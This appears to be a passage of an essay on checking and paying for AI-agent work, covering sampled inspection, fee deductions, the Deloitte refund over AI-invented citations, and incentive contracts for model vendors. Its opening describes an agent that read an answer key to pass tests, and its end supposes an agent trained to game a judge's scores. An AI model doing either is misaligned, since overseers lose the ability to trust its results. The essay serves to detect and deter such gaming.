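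In another example from that paper, an agent passed a test case that no honest agent could pass, which is how its developers noticed it had been reading the answer key. The supplier company could set up a similar check by including a few firms that have never published accounts while the grader still requires a revenue figure. Any report on those firms that passed would probably contain an invented number.

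Correcting the cause, when possible, is better than any of these checks. If the agent fails on 60 suppliers because it can't read scanned accounts, giving it a tool that can read them might fix most of the 60 reports and prevent the same failures next month. The company should also keep the results of first attempts, because the share that passes after retries is a poor measure of how well the agent works. The expert should check a new random sample from the corrected batch before releasing it.

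### Withholding part of the fee

When an outside vendor runs the agent, the company can reduce the fee after a failed batch. A US Navy manual, reproduced online by Integrated Publishing, gives an example from refuse collection. One base has 3,508 pickup stations with two collections a week each, or 28,064 pickups in a four-week month, and inspectors check a random sample of 315. They check a separate sample of 200 from the 3,440 pickups at a smaller base, so good service at one base can't offset poor service at the other.

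If the service is unsatisfactory and the contractor is clearly at fault, the Navy pays a percentage of the price equal to the percentage of the sample that was acceptable. Every defect in the sample counts towards the deduction, including those within the tolerated number. Suppose collection at the large base costs $50,000 a month, and inspectors find 30 missed pickups among the 315 sampled, enough to reject the service. The Navy withholds 9.5% of the price, or about $4,760. At that rate, the contractor missed roughly 2,670 pickups in total, and nearly all of them remain unidentified.

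The Office of Federal Procurement Policy used much the same formula to set deductions, as the first step in a series. The contracting officer sends the contractor a discrepancy report and makes the deduction that month, without waiting for a reply. The officer does the same after a second bad month. After a third, the officer considers a formal notice to correct the problems, and then termination. A failed batch can also trigger tightened inspection.

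Suppose the supplier-report vendor charges $25 a report, or $30,000 a month for 1,200 reports. If eight of the 80 sampled reports were unfit, the company would pay 90% of the bill and keep $3,000. That sample implies 120 unfit reports in the month, so the deduction would cover their price, but at $500 each they would do $60,000 of harm. Such a deduction is closer to a partial refund than to compensation, and whether it deters careless work depends on how much the vendor saves by being careless.

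### The contractor's objection

A vendor could fairly object that it loses $3,000 for eight unfit reports but nothing for seven, when the difference may be luck. The federal pamphlet's example has a similar jump. In it, a service makes up 10% of the price of a $100,000 monthly contract and is rejected if a sample of 50 contains eight or more defects. Under the pamphlet's formula, the contractor loses nothing for seven defects and $1,600 for eight.

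The size of the deduction is also uncertain. If 8 of 80 sampled reports are unfit, the true share in the whole batch could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%, and the deduction based on that share could be anywhere from $1,200 to $5,700. If 8% of a vendor's reports were unfit every month, the vendor would lose at least $3,000 in about 31% of months and nothing in the others.

However, sampling luck rarely hurts a vendor that meets the limit. At exactly 4% unfit, a batch fails 1.5% of the time, or about once every five and a half years. The expert's mistakes are a much bigger risk. If she misses 20% of unfit reports and wrongly rejects 5% of fit ones, a batch at 4% fails 31% of the time. The vendor would then lose $3,000 or more in nearly one month out of three, despite meeting the contract's requirements.

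When a batch fails, the vendor could appeal, and a second expert would reread the rejected reports in the sample to look for mistaken rejections. This would take only about eight hours. The second expert should also reread some of the reports that passed, because vendors will appeal only against rejections and the appeals would otherwise correct only the mistakes that hurt the vendor.

The company could also remove the jump by making a deduction every month in proportion to the share of work found unfit. At 4% unfit, the average deduction would be $1,200, and chance would typically move it by about $660 either way. Basing the deduction on the last 12 months would cut that variation to about $190, but a bad month would affect the vendor much more slowly. The two sides would have to agree on a slightly higher fee to offset the routine deductions, since a vendor within the limit currently pays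 nothing in most months.

### A refund for invented references

A buyer that has already paid may have to ask for its money back. In July 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the country's employment department a report on the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that the errors came to light on 22 August, when a journalist passed on the concerns of an academic who had read the report. The report attributed two books to a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed, and cited one of them on five different pages. Deloitte told the finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed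 to the errors. The employment department objected that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause.

In September the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment had depended on a final report of professional quality and because Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. According to CFO Dive, the firm refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

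The payment schedule determined the size of the refund, regardless of how many citations were false or how much harm they did. This avoids an argument over what a false citation is worth, but a buyer would be in a stronger position if it kept the last instalment until someone had checked the work. The check can be short. If one citation in ten were false, a reader who opened 20 at random would find at least one false citation about 88% of the time.

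Deloitte also corrected the report, including its summary of the court case. After a review directed by its own chief risk officer, the firm said that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. When a vendor's quality control has just failed, the buyer has good reason to ask someone else to check the rest of the work.

Deloitte was still responsible for the report even though AI tools had probably introduced the errors, so its client could ask for a refund. A company that runs its own agent has nobody to ask for one.

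### Who decides that an outcome was achieved

A buyer can agree to pay only for successes instead of deducting money for failures. Some vendors of customer-service agents, for example, charge for each enquiry the agent resolves. This moves some of the risk of poor work to the vendor, but the price depends on what counts as resolved. If an enquiry counts as resolved whenever the customer stops replying, the buyer also pays for customers who gave up.

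Suppose the company pays $25 for each supplier report that passes an automated grader, and the grader rejects 1% of fit reports and passes 60% of unfit ones. In a batch of 1,200 reports that is 10% unfit, about 1,141 would pass, including 72 unfit ones. The supplier would earn an average of $24.75 for a fit report and $15 for an unfit one, so it would gain only $9.75 by fixing an unfit report. If it could resubmit rejected reports without limit, it would eventually earn the full $25 for either kind, so the contract needs to cap resubmissions.

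Letting the company's expert decide creates the opposite problem, because the company saves $25 on each report it rejects. The company could also reject a report and still use its information about the supplier. The contract could require the company to delete rejected reports and let the vendor appeal to a reader whom both sides pay. Neither side should be able to change the definition of a fit report after work begins.

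### Paying enough to make the better model worthwhile

The size of the payment needed depends on how much the vendor could save. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) consider the common practice of charging per token, a short piece of text. A vendor paid this way can quietly send some requests to a cheaper model, and the customer may blame chance for the poor results. The researchers looked for the least expensive contract that makes using the best model most profitable for the vendor.

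With two models and a pass-or-fail check, the vendor gets nothing for a fail, and the payment for a pass has to be at least:

payment per pass = extra cost of the better model ÷ (its pass rate − the cheaper model's pass rate)

Suppose the better model costs the vendor $2 more per report and 4% of its reports are unfit, compared with 15% for the cheaper model. With a perfect inspector, the pass rates are 96% and 85%, so the payment is $2 ÷ 0.11, or about $18. With the grader described above, the pass rates are 97.4% and 93.2%, and the payment rises to about $47. The grader's errors shrink the difference in pass rates by a factor of 1 − m − f. When this factor is small, it also makes a corrected estimate of p unstable. Saig and colleagues prove more generally that a buyer can make up for a noisy evaluation by paying more.

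This works even if the expert reads only 80 of the 1,200 reports, chosen at random. The company could pay about $273 for each of those that is fit. With the better model, the vendor would earn about $20,900 a month from these payments, and a flat payment of about $9,100 would bring the total to the present $30,000. Switching to the cheaper model would save the vendor $2,400 but reduce its expected payments by the same amount, so a slightly larger bonus per fit report would make the better model more profitable. Chance would typically move the monthly total by only about $480, because the payment rises steadily with each fit report and has no cutoff.

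Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from benchmark results for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama. The contract cost more for the easier of two coding benchmarks, because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller there. Buyers rarely know the vendor's costs, and contracts that worked for any costs within an assumed range had to pay about 15% more per pass on both benchmarks.

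For conversations that an AI judge scored from 1 to 10, the researchers compared contracts with different aims. The cheapest on average, at about $4.80 per million tokens, paid only for the highest scores, but its payments varied so much that a cautious vendor might refuse it. Another contract paid nothing for the lowest scores, a fixed amount for the middle ones, and extra for the highest. It cost about 14% more on average but reduced the spread of payments by more than two-thirds.

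These results depend on both sides knowing how each model's scores are distributed, and Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark prompts don't reflect the variety of real requests. Their analysis also lets the vendor choose only which model to use. A real vendor could train its agent to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and a contract that pays extra for the highest scores would give it a reason to do so.
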